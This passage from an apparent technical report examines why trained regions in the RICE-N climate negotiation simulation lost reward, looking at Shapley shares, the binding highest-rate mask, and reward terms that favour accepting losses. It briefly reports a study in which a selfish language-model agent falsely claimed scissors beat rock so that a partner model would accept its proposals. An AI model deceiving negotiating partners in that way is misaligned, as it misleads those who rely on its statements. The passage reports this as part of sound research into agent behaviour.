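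A researcher can reset an action in one region or in all of them, and the results may differ. When Moll-Elsborg and colleagues reduced one country's mitigation and kept everything else fixed, that country gained but the total fell, so its mitigation had been helping the group at its own expense. In RICE-N, the sweep suggests that resetting mitigation everywhere would raise the total as well, but only the replay would show whether this holds for the policies the regions learned.

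### When the order of resetting matters

Suppose a region produces 100 units in a single step. It pays for mitigation first, then saves a share of what is left and consumes the rest. Without negotiation, it spends nothing on mitigation and saves 20%, so it consumes 80. With negotiation, it spends 20% on mitigation and saves 50%, so it consumes 40. These invented numbers give the following combinations:

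| Mitigation | Savings | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated (20%) | Negotiated (50%) | 40 |
| Reset (0%) | Negotiated (50%) | 50 |
| Negotiated (20%) | Reset (20%) | 64 |
| Reset (0%) | Reset (20%) | 80 |

Resetting mitigation alone recovers 10 units and resetting savings alone recovers 24. These add up to 34 of the 40 units lost, and the remaining 6 come from the interaction between the two. A region that saves half its output consumes only half of the output it gains by giving up mitigation, so resetting mitigation recovers less while savings are high.

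Resetting the actions one after the other accounts for all 40 units, but the split depends on the order, and neither order is more correct. Resetting mitigation first recovers 10 units, and resetting savings next recovers the other 30. In the reverse order, savings recover 24 and mitigation recovers 16.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, settles this by averaging each action's effect over all possible orders. Mitigation gets 13, the average of 10 and 16, and savings get 27, the average of 30 and 24. The shares always add up to the whole loss, and an action that makes no difference in any combination gets zero. Five actions can be reset in 120 orders, but the outcomes of the 32 combinations are enough to calculate the shares, because the outcome depends only on which actions have been reset.

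A share can also be negative. If ending trade raised the regions' reward, exports would get a negative share of the loss, and the other actions' shares would add up to more than 100%.

Actions can interact much more strongly than in this example. Goods move between two regions only if one asks for them and the other is willing to export. If negotiation had stopped both the requests and the exports, resetting either one alone would recover none of the loss, and a researcher who tried only single resets would conclude that trade didn't matter. The Shapley value would give each action half of the effect. In RICE-N, desired imports stayed about the same, so resetting the export limit should be enough to restart trade.

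The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a loss, but it doesn't predict how much a repair would recover. Mitigation's share in the example is 13, yet a designer who removed only the mitigation would recover 10. The shares also depend on how the researcher groups the actions. Treating imports and exports as a single "trade" action can change the other actions' shares.

### The remaining explanations of the climate loss

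Mitigation is the most likely source of most of the loss. It rose under negotiation, it reduces output immediately, and the sweep suggests that a century is too short for the regions to recover the lost output. Savings are the second most likely source, if the direction of change shown in the table is correct. The collapse in exports could have made the loss larger or smaller. Tariffs and desired imports probably changed too little to have contributed much.

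No published study found so far has run the full decomposition on this loss, so it is unclear whether mitigation accounts for nearly all of the 12.6 units of reward that the regions lost or only half. The answer would help locate the cause. The standard protocol can force a region to mitigate, so if the loss came from mitigation, the protocol would be the first thing to check. But the protocol lets each region choose its savings rate, so if much of the loss came from savings, poor learning would be a more likely explanation.

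## Checking whether the protocol imposed the loss

RICE-N's standard protocol might give a region no way to avoid a costly commitment to mitigate, in which case even a perfectly trained region would lose. Or it might let regions refuse the commitment but bind any region that hasn't learned how to refuse. The evidence favors the second possibility, although no published study found so far has run the tests that would settle the question.

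### How a region becomes bound

Zhang and colleagues call the protocol Bilateral Negotiation and present it as an example of what the simulation can handle. The regions go through the same sequence at every five-year step:

1. Each region sends a proposal to every other region. The proposal contains a promise, which is the mitigation rate the sender offers for itself, and a request, which is the rate it wants from the receiver. With 27 regions sending 26 proposals each, there are 702 in a round.
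2. Each region accepts or rejects each of the 26 proposals it received. It has to answer the proposal as a whole, so it can't take the promise and refuse the request.
3. The simulation looks up every rate that now applies to a region, both the promises that others accepted from it and the requests that it accepted. The highest becomes the region's floor.
4. An action mask removes all mitigation rates below the floor. The region picks from the remaining rates and also chooses its savings, trade and tariffs.

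Suppose region A promises region B a rate of 0.3 and requests 0.5 in return, and B accepts. A also accepts a request for 0.7 from region C. A's floor is then 0.7, so its promise to B makes no difference. B's floor is 0.5 if B accepts nothing else and no region accepts B's promises.

The highest-rate rule makes sense because a region that has agreed to 0.3 with one partner and 0.7 with another can keep both agreements only by mitigating at 0.7 or more. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a region isn't bound by proposals it rejects. Agreements last one step, and then the regions negotiate again.

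### Why random bargaining leads to high floors

Renting and colleagues argue that these rules impose high mitigation even on untrained regions. Their argument depends on how many proposals involve each region, which they count as 54. Under the rules the number is 52, because a region sends 26 and receives 26, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

None of the RICE-N papers calculates how likely a high floor is, but anyone can work it out from the rules. Suppose regions that have learned nothing choose each of ten mitigation levels equally often and accept half of all proposals. The chance that a particular proposal holds a region to the top level is 1/10 × 1/2, or 5%. The chance that at least one of the 52 does so is

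1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

The table shows the same calculation for regions that accept less often, assuming that the ten rate levels run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

| Share of proposals accepted | Chance that the floor is 0.9 | Average floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 73% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.20 |

Even if the regions turn down 19 out of 20 proposals, the average region must avoid 60% of its emissions. The regions probably resemble the first row at the start of training, because a new neural network usually gives similar probabilities to all actions.

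The three barely trained protocols that Renting and colleagues entered in the competition exploited this effect. Regions negotiated mitigation rates in one, savings rates in another and both in the third, and the mask raised whichever rates they negotiated. The researchers conclude that what looks like learned negotiation in RICE-N probably comes from random behavior, favorable masking, or both.

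### What happened to trained regions

The calculation describes untrained regions, but the 8% loss occurred after 40,000 episodes of training. *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation* has the best evidence on trained regions, a list of floors that are all 0.9.

Random bargaining could produce this result. If the list shows a single step, there is about a 14% chance that all 27 regions reach the top level together, assuming the regions are independent. If it shows averages over many steps, random bargaining would almost always produce the same list, because an average floor of 0.89 rounds to 0.9. But regions that had learned to make and accept ambitious proposals would have the same floors, so the floors don't prove that the trained regions were still answering at random.

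*Dynamic Grouping* treats the uniform floors as a flaw in the model, which ignores the differences between regions, and doesn't discuss the mask. The highest-rate rule is a simpler explanation, because when each region takes the highest of many proposals, nearly all regions reach the top of the scale, however different their economies are.

The paper's own protocol, which groups similar regions, led to floors between 0.1 and 0.9, with only six regions at 0.9. These floors seem to fit regional circumstances better, but the result could be partly chance. If regions exchanged proposals only within their group, a region in a group of four would be involved in six proposals instead of 52. Under random bargaining, it would then have a 26% chance of a 0.9 floor, close to the six in 27 reported in the paper. Repeating the training would help distinguish fit from chance, because floors that fit regional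 circumstances should stay much the same between runs.

Renting and colleagues found that the protocol performed better after one episode of training than after long training. This is compatible with the 0.9 floors, because performance could fall without regions learning to avoid high floors. The competition judged performance by output as well as temperature, and training lowers output even without negotiation because regions learn to save less. That could lower a protocol's overall performance even if every floor remained at 0.9.

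The two papers therefore agree that the protocol produces very high mitigation, and they may not disagree about the effect of training. To find out, researchers would have to report the climate index and the floors separately after one episode and after many.

### A region can still refuse

A region that promises nothing and rejects every proposal has a floor of zero, which no other region can change. The mask then removes none of its options, so the rules alone can't force a loss on a fully trained, selfish region.

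A region also seems to lose very little by refusing. Because tariffs and import limits don't hurt the region they target, Renting and colleagues conclude that regions have no leverage in negotiations. A region that refuses while the other 26 remain bound even benefits from their emission cuts. Those cuts make its trading partners somewhat poorer, which could reduce its gains from trade, but that effect is probably small. If every region refused, the outcome would be the same as without negotiation.

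A fully trained region might still accept a proposal that benefited it, such as one that exchanged a small cut of its own for a large cut elsewhere, but it wouldn't keep accepting proposals that left it worse off than refusing. If trained regions do keep accepting such proposals, something must have prevented them from learning to refuse. The protocol itself may have made refusing hard to learn.

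When everyone is bargaining at random, a region that rejects a request for the top level lowers its floor only if none of the other 51 proposals holds it at the top, which has a probability of 0.95^51, or about 7%. Even then, the floor usually drops by just one level, to 0.8. On average, one rejection lowers the floor by less than 0.01. The training algorithm has to detect this small benefit among the effects of the region's 520 answers per episode and all its other actions.

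Rejecting every request doesn't help much either if the region keeps making random promises. Others accept half of its 26 promises, so it still has a 74% chance of a 0.9 floor, and its average floor falls only from 0.89 to 0.87. The same happens if it promises nothing but still accepts half of the requests. To escape a high floor, a region has to learn both to reject requests and to stop making promises, and learning only one gains it very little.

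Regions are also unlikely to discover the benefits of a low floor by accident. Under random bargaining, a region has a floor of 0.5 or less about once in 110,000 steps. Training for 40,000 episodes covers 800,000 steps, so a region would have a floor that low about seven times, and would practically never have a floor of zero.

Learning is still possible, because each rejection has a larger effect if regions gradually reject more. When only 5% of proposals succeed, rejecting a request for the top level lowers the floor about 77% of the time. The beginning should therefore be the hardest part, because nearly every region is bound several times over. But Marjou and colleagues saw no significant change in their results between 10,000 and 40,000 episodes, which suggests that training had stalled by then, either at the start of this process or partway through.

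In a smaller negotiation, rejecting a proposal is much more likely to lower an agent's commitment. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues simulated four countries that also had to follow the highest commitment they had accepted, but each country was party to only six proposals a year, with three possible levels. Under random bargaining, rejecting a top-level request would lower a country's commitment about 40% of the time. When the penalty for breaking an agreement was high, at least one country ended training with no accepted proposals, so learning agents can avoid being bound under this kind of rule.

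### Tests that need no new training

The first test is to run the protocol with regions that have learned nothing about negotiating. It is better to start with the actions that trained regions chose without negotiation than to use completely untrained regions, which also save and trade at random and so earn less for reasons unrelated to the protocol. The researcher draws random proposals and answers, works out each region's floor, and raises its mitigation rate to that floor wherever it was lower. All other actions stay as recorded.

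If random bargaining lowers the collective reward by about 12.6 units, as negotiation did for Marjou and colleagues, random bargaining is enough to explain the loss, and we need not assume that the regions preferred what they agreed to. If the reduction is much smaller, either the trained regions committed to more than they would have by chance, or much of the loss came from savings and trade. A much larger reduction would suggest that the regions had already learned during training to avoid some of the damage.

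The second test is to record how often the mask removes a rate the region would otherwise have chosen. For every region and step, the log should contain the floor, the chosen mitigation rate, and the rate the same region chose at that step without negotiation. If regions usually mitigate well above their floors, the mask isn't raising their mitigation. If they nearly always choose the lowest rate the mask allows, and chose much lower rates without negotiation, the mask is probably forcing them to mitigate more.

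If 0.9 is the top of the scale, a floor of 0.9 means the mask leaves the region only one mitigation rate. The researcher then can't infer the region's preferences from its behavior, and the region can't learn what a lower rate would have earned. The probabilities that the network gave to the forbidden rates before the mask removed them are also unreliable, because the region may never have tried those rates under negotiation, so its network has had little chance to learn their value.

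The log should also show which proposals set each floor. Under random bargaining, an average of 2.6 accepted proposals hold a region at the top level at once. If trained regions have ten or more, refusing one will hardly ever help them. If they usually have just one, refusing should be easier to learn, and the researcher should look more closely at why they don't learn it. It is also useful to log the share of proposals each region accepts, since a share near one half suggests that the region has learned little about how to answer them, while a share near 100% means that training has pushed it towards accepting.

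The third test is to make one region reject every proposal while the others continue as trained. The region must also promise zero, since its own promises would otherwise keep its floor high. Because it may have had little experience of low floors, it might choose a high mitigation rate even when free to choose a low one. The researcher should therefore give it the mitigation rates it used without negotiation. Comparing its reward with and without this last change shows how much of the result comes from refusing alone.

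If the region's reward returns to at least the level it had without negotiation, the region would have done better by refusing. The protocol made the loss possible, but a region that had learned more could have avoided it. If the reward stays low, refusing doesn't help, and the researcher has to find out why. For example, the other regions might react by trading less, or the loss might come from the region's own savings.

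The test is worth repeating for each of the 27 regions and then for all of them together. A region that refuses alone still benefits from the others' emission cuts, so its gain could overstate what it would gain if every region refused. If a loss remains when all regions refuse and return to their earlier mitigation rates, it must come from the other actions.

### Tests that need new training

The remaining tests change the rules, so the regions have to train again. The researcher first replaces the highest-rate rule but keeps the proposals, the answers and the mask. If the lowest accepted rate became the floor instead, regions that bargain at random would have a 93% chance of a floor of zero. The same behavior would then lead to almost no required mitigation instead of the maximum, so a high floor is weak evidence of what the regions want.

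The lowest-rate rule isn't ideal for an experiment, however, because a region could reduce its floor to zero by getting a single partner to accept a promise of zero. Averaging the accepted rates is more informative. Random bargaining would then give floors of about 0.45, and rejecting one request for the top level would lower the floor by about 0.02 every time. That effect is more than twice the average under the highest-rate rule, and much more consistent.

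If the loss shrinks under averaging, the researcher still has to find out why, because the new rule both lowers the typical floor and makes refusing easier to learn. Acceptance rates can help separate these effects. If regions accept as many proposals as before and make similar offers but lose less, the improvement comes directly from the lower floors. If they reject far more, the highest-rate rule was probably preventing them from learning to refuse. If the loss stays the same even though the floors fall, the highest-rate rule wasn't the cause.

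*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* uses a stricter rule. Agents propose their own future actions, then decide whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if every agent commits, and otherwise they all choose freely. If 27 agents each decided by coin toss, they would all commit about once in 134 million attempts. Agents that have learned nothing would therefore almost never be bound under this rule, whereas in RICE-N they are almost certain to be. If the loss persisted under the stricter rule, accidental commitments couldn't be the cause.

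In the final test, the researcher removes the mask, lets the regions break their agreements, and retrains them. Retraining is important because regions trained behind a mask may behave almost at random when forbidden rates become available. If mitigation and the loss both disappear after retraining, the regions had been mitigating because the mask forced them to. This result is more likely, since Moll-Elsborg and colleagues found that non-binding agreements did little to stop countries from free-riding. If the loss remains but mitigation falls, the cause must be another action, such as savings. If mitigation stays high, the researcher should check whether the reward favors it, and then whether the regions have finished learning.

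Renting and colleagues also object to the mask because nobody can force a real state to keep its agreements. They would prefer other states to make breaking an agreement unattractive. Their objection also limits what we can infer about real negotiations from the 8% loss, because a real government could abandon a ruinous emissions target it had agreed to, which a region in RICE-N cannot do.

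## Checking whether the reward asks for the sacrifice

An agent that is free to refuse a deal that lowers its economic payoff may still accept it because accepting earns more reward. The designer may have intended this, for example by giving a team of agents a common goal, or may have caused it by accident with a bonus or a badly chosen reward scale. Either way, more training won't remove the loss, because it will make the agent accept such deals more reliably.

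Researchers who have the reward formula can usually calculate whether accepting a lower economic payoff increases the agent's reward. Without it, they can try to infer this from the deals the agent accepts and refuses, but that is less reliable.

### How much loss a weight on others can justify

Suppose a deal costs an agent L units of payoff, compared with its best alternative, and gives its partner G units. If the agent puts a weight w on its partner's payoff, the deal changes its reward by

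−L + w × G

The reward therefore favors the deal whenever

w > L / G

In the two-agent example, the payoffs are (4, 4) for no deal, (6, 4) for deal A and (3, 9) for deal B. Moving from no deal to deal B lowers agent 1's payoff by 1 and raises agent 2's by 5, so agent 1 prefers B to no deal once w exceeds 1/5, or 0.2. Moving from deal A to deal B lowers agent 1's payoff by 3 and raises agent 2's by 5, so agent 1 prefers B to A only once w exceeds 3/5, or 0.6. When w is between 0.2 and 0.6, agent 1 will accept B if the alternative is no deal, but will choose A if A is available.

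With more than two agents, G is the total change in the others' payoffs, so a small weight can justify a large loss if many agents benefit. With 27 agents and w = 1/26, as in the earlier example, an agent will give up one unit if the other 26 gain more than one unit each on average.

The weight can also be negative, which means the agent earns reward when others lose. At w = −1, an agent will give up one unit to make its partner lose more than one. With three or more agents, a negative weight can explain a loss for everyone, which a positive weight can't. If three agents each lose one unit at w = −1, each agent's reward falls by 1 for its own loss and rises by 2 for the others' losses, a net gain of 1.

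### Full sharing leaves the split undecided

Suppose two agents divide a fixed total S and one of them keeps x. Its reward is

x + w × (S − x) = (1 − w) × x + w × S

The last term is the same for every split, so each extra unit the agent keeps adds 1 − w to its reward. At w = 0.9, an extra unit adds only 0.1. At w = 1, it adds nothing, and splits of 10–0, 5–5 and 0–10 all score 10.

A fully shared reward then doesn't determine who gets what, so the split depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting values of the agents' networks or which agent moves first. A different seed may favor a different agent, so an average over many runs can look fair even if every run is lopsided. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating agents with a common payoff as a single decision-maker gives the correct optimal value but doesn't show which of several equally good joint actions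 each agent will select.

Full sharing also removes the agent's reason to refuse a bad split, so it will accept any deal whose total is higher than the total for no deal. In the example, it would accept (0, 9) because 9 is more than the no-deal total of 8. A self-interested partner can therefore demand everything.

### Experiments with shared and individual rewards

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou et al., 2018) compared the two kinds of reward by training "selfish" agents on their own payoff and "prosocial" agents on the sum of both agents' payoffs. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each was given only its own values for the items, from 0 to 10. Depending on the experiment, the agents could see each other's proposals, send messages made of arbitrary symbols, do both, or do neither. Either agent could end the game by accepting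 the other's latest proposal. If time ran out, both got nothing.

The table gives the share of the highest possible joint payoff that each pair reached, averaged over 20 training runs.

| What the agents could exchange | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals and messages | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Agents with a shared reward did well even when they didn't communicate. One agent can achieve most of the joint score alone by keeping every item it values above the average of 5 and giving away the rest, which should bring the pair to about 93% of the maximum. A high joint score therefore doesn't show that the agents negotiated, or that both of them did well.

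The shared reward left agents vulnerable to selfish ones. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial ones. When this agent was selfish, it took between 76% and 100% of the most it could have gained. If it could also identify its partner, it took at least 95%.

But individual rewards also led to lopsided deals. When selfish agents could exchange only messages, they couldn't see the proposals they were accepting, and they randomly alternated in taking all the items. The agent left with nothing was rewarded only for its own payoff, not its partner's. It lost nothing by accepting blindly, because it would also have received nothing if time had run out.

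*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) uses a simpler version of the game. The agents know each other's values, state their demands at the same time, and always receive a division. An agent that demands p of an item when its partner demands q gets the share p / max(5, p + q), where neither demand can exceed 5. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. If both always demand the maximum, they split every item equally and each averages 1.5 per item. If each takes only the items worth 5 to it and leaves the rest to the other, each averages 2.5.

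Agents with individual rewards learned to demand the maximum. Agents with a shared reward did well with each other, but they did not learn to retaliate when selfish agents exploited them. Training in this game was unstable, so the researchers tested each agent at its best point in training instead of at the end. The result might be less clear for agents from the end of training.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in language models. In their Trust-and-Split game, each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agents then split ten coins, each worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each sends a message, then both claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The researchers trained a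 7-billion-parameter model with eight random seeds and measured the average payoff per round.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both have a shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Both have an individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| First shared, second individual | 17.5 | 50.6 |

Selfish agents earned little together because both claimed every coin. The reward favored this, since a selfish agent gets more by claiming everything, whatever its partner does. A low payoff for both agents can therefore come from too little concern for others as well as from too much. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) likewise found that caring about partners can raise an agent's own payoff in games where cooperating benefits an agent only if the others cooperate too.

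The agent that earned 17.5 would have earned 27.5 by claiming every coin, as its partner did. The shared reward explains only part of this difference. Against a partner that claims everything, the agent maximizes the pair's total by claiming all the coins when they are worth 10 to it and none when they are worth 1. This would earn it 50 in half the rounds and nothing in the other half, an average of 25. Maximizing the shared reward therefore means giving up 2.5 units, and the other 7.5 must come from behavior that was poor even by the shared reward. The pair's total was 68.1, when 77.5 was possible. The agent had trained with partners that shared its reward, so it had probably learned little about dealing with a greedy one.

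A second game in the same paper has no messages and makes the agents' values public, so the researchers could write fixed policies for it by hand. An agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 against a greedy partner, which earned 141.7. Two greedy agents earned 82.5 each. Cooperating with a greedy partner instead of being greedy too therefore lowered the agent's payoff by 14.2 and raised the partner's by 59.2. By the L/G condition, the threshold is 14.2/59.2, or 0.24. An agent that puts more weight than that on its partner's payoff earns more reward by letting a greedy partner exploit it than by being greedy in return.

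In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) set each model's reward to its own payoff plus λ times its partner's, so λ is the same as w. They had copies of GPT-3.5 bargain over books, hats and balls, kept the dialogues that scored above average, and trained the model on them for up to ten rounds. After training, 89.6% of games at λ = 1 ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with 46.0% at λ = 0.

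Average payoffs differed much less, at about 6.1 per player with the shared reward and 5.8 with the individual one. The shared reward also lost its advantage in Pareto-optimal deals when the models played with people. With it, 38.0% of those games ended in such a deal, against 49.0% with the individual reward. At λ = −1, the models often failed to reach any agreement with people. This may be because an even deal gives no more reward than no deal at that weight, but the models had also overfitted to playing against themselves.

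These experiments show that a shared reward can lead an agent to accept a small share, but they can't test the L/G condition's prediction that it would accept less than its walk-away payoff. In the games of Cao and Liao, an agent gets zero if there is no deal, and no valid deal can give it less. The games of Duque and Piche have no option to walk away.

### Other reward terms with the same effect

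A weight on others is only one way for a reward to favor a loss.

**A bonus for reaching agreement.** If every deal adds k to the reward, the agent will accept any loss smaller than k, as agent 1 did earlier when a bonus of 2 made deal B attractive. Even a bonus of 0.05 at each of 20 steps adds up to 1 over an episode, more than some regions in RICE-N earned in a century. A penalty for every round without agreement works the same way.

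**The reward may score no deal too low.** If the reward for no deal is e units below the agent's true walk-away payoff, the agent will accept a deal that falls short of that payoff by any amount less than e. This error can occur when an owner uses an agent outside the game it trained in. In many bargaining games, failing to agree is worth nothing. A seller with another buyer waiting might have a fallback worth 4, but an agent that learned to score failure as 0 will sell for 3.

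When a negotiator can only accept one deal or walk away, a bonus of 2 for making the deal has the same effect as a no-deal score that is 2 too low, so only reading the code can reveal which one is responsible.

**A penalty for inequality.** The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a common form of this penalty in 1999:

reward = own payoff − a × (amount the agent is behind) − b × (amount the agent is ahead)

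Suppose the payoffs are (8, 2) without a deal and (6, 6) with one. If b = 0.5, agent 1 scores no deal at 8 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 5 and the deal at 6, so it accepts the deal even though its payoff falls by 2. If a deal doesn't leave agent 1 behind its partner, agent 1 accepts whenever b exceeds L / (L + G), where L is its own loss and G is its partner's gain. Here that threshold is 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3.

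The same penalty can favor an outcome that is worse for both agents. Suppose the agents get (4, 9) if they make no deal and (3, 3) under another outcome. With a = 0.5, agent 1 scores no deal at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the other outcome at 3, so it prefers the other outcome even though it loses one unit and its partner loses six. A positive weight on the partner's payoff would never favor an outcome that is worse for both.

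If the reward adds m for each unit of progress towards an environmental or social goal, the agent accepts an economic loss L whenever m × progress is larger than L. For example, if m is more than 10 per degree, the agent accepts a deal that lowers its economic payoff by 1 unit and prevents 0.1 degrees of warming.

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* trained 12 regional agents under 100 different weightings of the temperature and output terms in their shared reward. One policy started with the lowest output of those the paper compared in detail because its reward weighting favored the climate. Its output eventually caught up with that of a conventional climate-economy model, helped by faster growth after 2150.

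The exact formula for the reward also matters. The temperature term in that study is 1 divided by the warming in degrees, so cutting warming from 3 to 2 degrees adds 1/6 to the raw reward, while cutting it from 4 to 3 adds only 1/12. A region may accept an economic loss for the first cut but refuse the same loss for the second.

Emission cuts don't prove that the reward includes such a goal. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) gave agents options such as slowing economic growth or making renewable energy cheaper. Two agents that earned reward for staying far from limits on carbon and poverty consistently reached a sustainable future. When one of them instead earned reward only for economic output, the pair still sometimes reached a sustainable future, because carbon reduces output in that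 model.

**A discount factor that favors later gains.** A deal that costs L now and returns H after t steps raises the agent's return if

γ^t × H > L

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a deal costs 1 now and returns 2 after ten steps. At γ = 0.95, the later gain is worth 1.20 today, so the agent accepts. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.70. An owner who discounts at 0.9 therefore loses from a deal that an agent with a factor of 0.95 will accept.

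With too little discounting, an agent can also earn more by delaying. In the simulation by Rudd-Jones and colleagues, reaching the sustainable future ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. Without discounting, an agent could earn more by holding off an opponent that maximised carbon than by reaching the goal. The researchers discounted rewards to avoid this.

### Reading the code and scoring the alternatives

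The researcher should first find the reward value that the code passes to the training algorithm. The totals that the software displays may differ from it, as the collective reward does in RICE-N. The researcher should then check whether the value includes bonuses, penalties or sums over several agents, and check the discount factor and the value given to failed negotiations.

Scaling is easy to overlook. Suppose the code divides each agent's payoff by the most that agent could earn, M₁ or M₂, and then adds the results:

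u₁ / M₁ + u₂ / M₂

Suppose the reward divides each agent's payoff by the most that agent could earn, giving u₁ / M₁ + u₂ / M₂. Multiplying this by M₁ doesn't change which deal is best, and it gives u₁ + (M₁ / M₂) × u₂. If agent 1 could earn up to 10 and agent 2 up to 2, each point of agent 2's payoff counts five times as much as a point of agent 1's, even though the code seems to treat the agents equally. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the sum of both payoffs by a single number.

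The training algorithm can also bring in the partner's payoff when the reward doesn't. Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues propose, leaves each agent's reward alone but changes how the agent learns from it. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. The method adds this term to agent 1's advantage:

β × γ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × (agent 2's current advantage)

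Here β sets the strength of the term. Training favors actions that help agent 2 when the game has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 when it has gone badly. A researcher who read only the reward function would record w = 0 and miss this effect.

The next step is to score each deal the agent accepted and the alternatives it passed up. The table shows these scores for agent 1 under several rewards.

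| Agent 1's reward | No deal | Deal A | Deal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| w = 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| w = 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Bonus of 2 for any deal | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| No deal scored as 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Inequality penalty, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Four of these rewards score deal B higher than no deal, so we learn little about the cause when an agent accepts B. We learn more when the agent chooses between the two deals, because only the fully shared reward scores B higher than A. A bonus that is the same for every deal can't explain why an agent gives up A for B. The inequality penalty causes a different loss, because agent 1 refuses deal A and gets 4 instead of 6.

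In a simulation with many steps, the log doesn't record what would have happened if the agent had refused. To find out, the researcher has to return to the moment of the decision, make the agent refuse, let all the agents continue as trained, and average the return over several runs. If accepting gives a higher return but a lower payoff, the sacrifice increases the agent's reward. If refusing gives a higher return, the reward can't explain why the agent accepted.

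This check is easy for the climate loss, because the regions' own reward is what fell by about 8%. Accepting could still earn a region more reward if refusing would have left it even worse off, but regions in RICE-N seem unable to punish one another.

The only other candidate is the discount factor, since the training algorithm may give later steps less weight than the reported totals do. Researchers could check this by applying the training discount to the rewards recorded with and without negotiation. Discounting probably wouldn't explain the loss, because mitigation reduces a region's output immediately and its benefits come later, so discounting should make mitigation less attractive.

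### Inferring the weight from an agent's choices

Sometimes a researcher has a trained agent but not its reward code, or suspects that the agent learned something other than what the code rewards. The researcher can then offer the agent single take-it-or-leave-it deals that vary L and G independently, and find where it switches from accepting to refusing.

Suppose an agent gives these results:

| Partner's gain (G) | Largest loss the agent accepts |
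|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 |

The largest acceptable loss rises by 2 for every 5 units the partner gains, so w is 2/5, or 0.4. The agent also accepts a loss of 1 when its partner gains nothing. A weight on others can't explain that, but a bonus for agreement or an undervalued no-deal outcome can. The results fit the line

largest acceptable loss = 1 + 0.4 × G

A researcher who tested only G = 5 would have divided 3 by 5 and estimated the weight at 0.6, which is 50% too high. Testing several values of G separates the weight from the bonus.

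The precision of the estimate depends on how closely the offers are spaced. If the researcher raised the losses in steps of 0.5, the true switching points could be up to half a unit above the figures in the table. The weight would then be between 0.35 and 0.45.

Many trained agents don't switch sharply but accept with a probability that changes gradually. Duque and colleagues assume that an agent chooses each action in proportion to the exponential of its value. Under that assumption, with k for the bonus,

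log(chance of accepting / chance of refusing) = β × (k + w × G − L)

The researcher can fit this equation to the answers by logistic regression. The weight w is the effect of raising G by one unit divided by the effect of lowering L by one unit. If raising G by 5 changes the agent's answers as much as lowering L by 2, w is again 0.4.

Changing the walk-away payoffs while keeping L and G the same also helps distinguish a fixed weight on others from an inequality penalty. With a fixed weight, the agent should give the same answers whoever starts out richer, whereas an inequality penalty should make it concede more when it is ahead.

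### When the inferred weight misleads

The method assumes that the agent understands the offers and chooses what its reward favors. This assumption is doubtful for offers unlike those in training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents with a shared reward had w = 1 by design. But against greedy partners, they received at most 3.5 coins on average in the rounds when coins were worth 10 to them, though claiming everything would have given them at least 5. Each coin they gave up lowered their own payoff by 10 and raised their partner's by 1. If we treat that as a preference, L/G gives a w above 10. More likely, they gave up the coins because they had rarely met such partners.

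The agent may also be wrong about G. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model that was not trained during the experiment. The selfish agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it seem to value the coins more, and the larger model accepted proposals based on this claim. The researcher should therefore state both sides' payoffs in every test offer and check that the agent can repeat them correctly.

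An agent that expects to meet its partner again may concede for selfish reasons. When Piche and colleagues trained selfish agents against fixed partners that punished greed and rewarded cooperation, the selfish agents learned to cooperate. Each concession lowered their payoff in that round but raised it later, so measuring only the immediate loss would suggest that they put positive weight on the partner's payoff when the true weight was zero. Testing with single offers and no later rounds reduces this problem, but an agent trained only in long games may still behave as if more rounds were coming.

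Language models keep habits from their earlier training when they negotiate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and statistical agents, and found that language models tended to make concessions and proposals designed to win acceptance. A model may make such concessions even if its negotiation reward doesn't favor them, and training on economic results can change this behavior. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way captured more than twice as much of the gains from trade as leading general-purpose models.

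Instructions are no more reliable as a guide to behavior. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told language models to be greedy, fair or selfless while dividing $10 (*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*). The models nearly always chose a strategy that matched the instruction, but the greedy and selfless ones got less extreme shares than the researchers expected of people with those motives. The researchers suspect that earlier training on human preferences made the models more moderate. An estimate of w based on those shares would understate how greedy or selfless the models were told to be.

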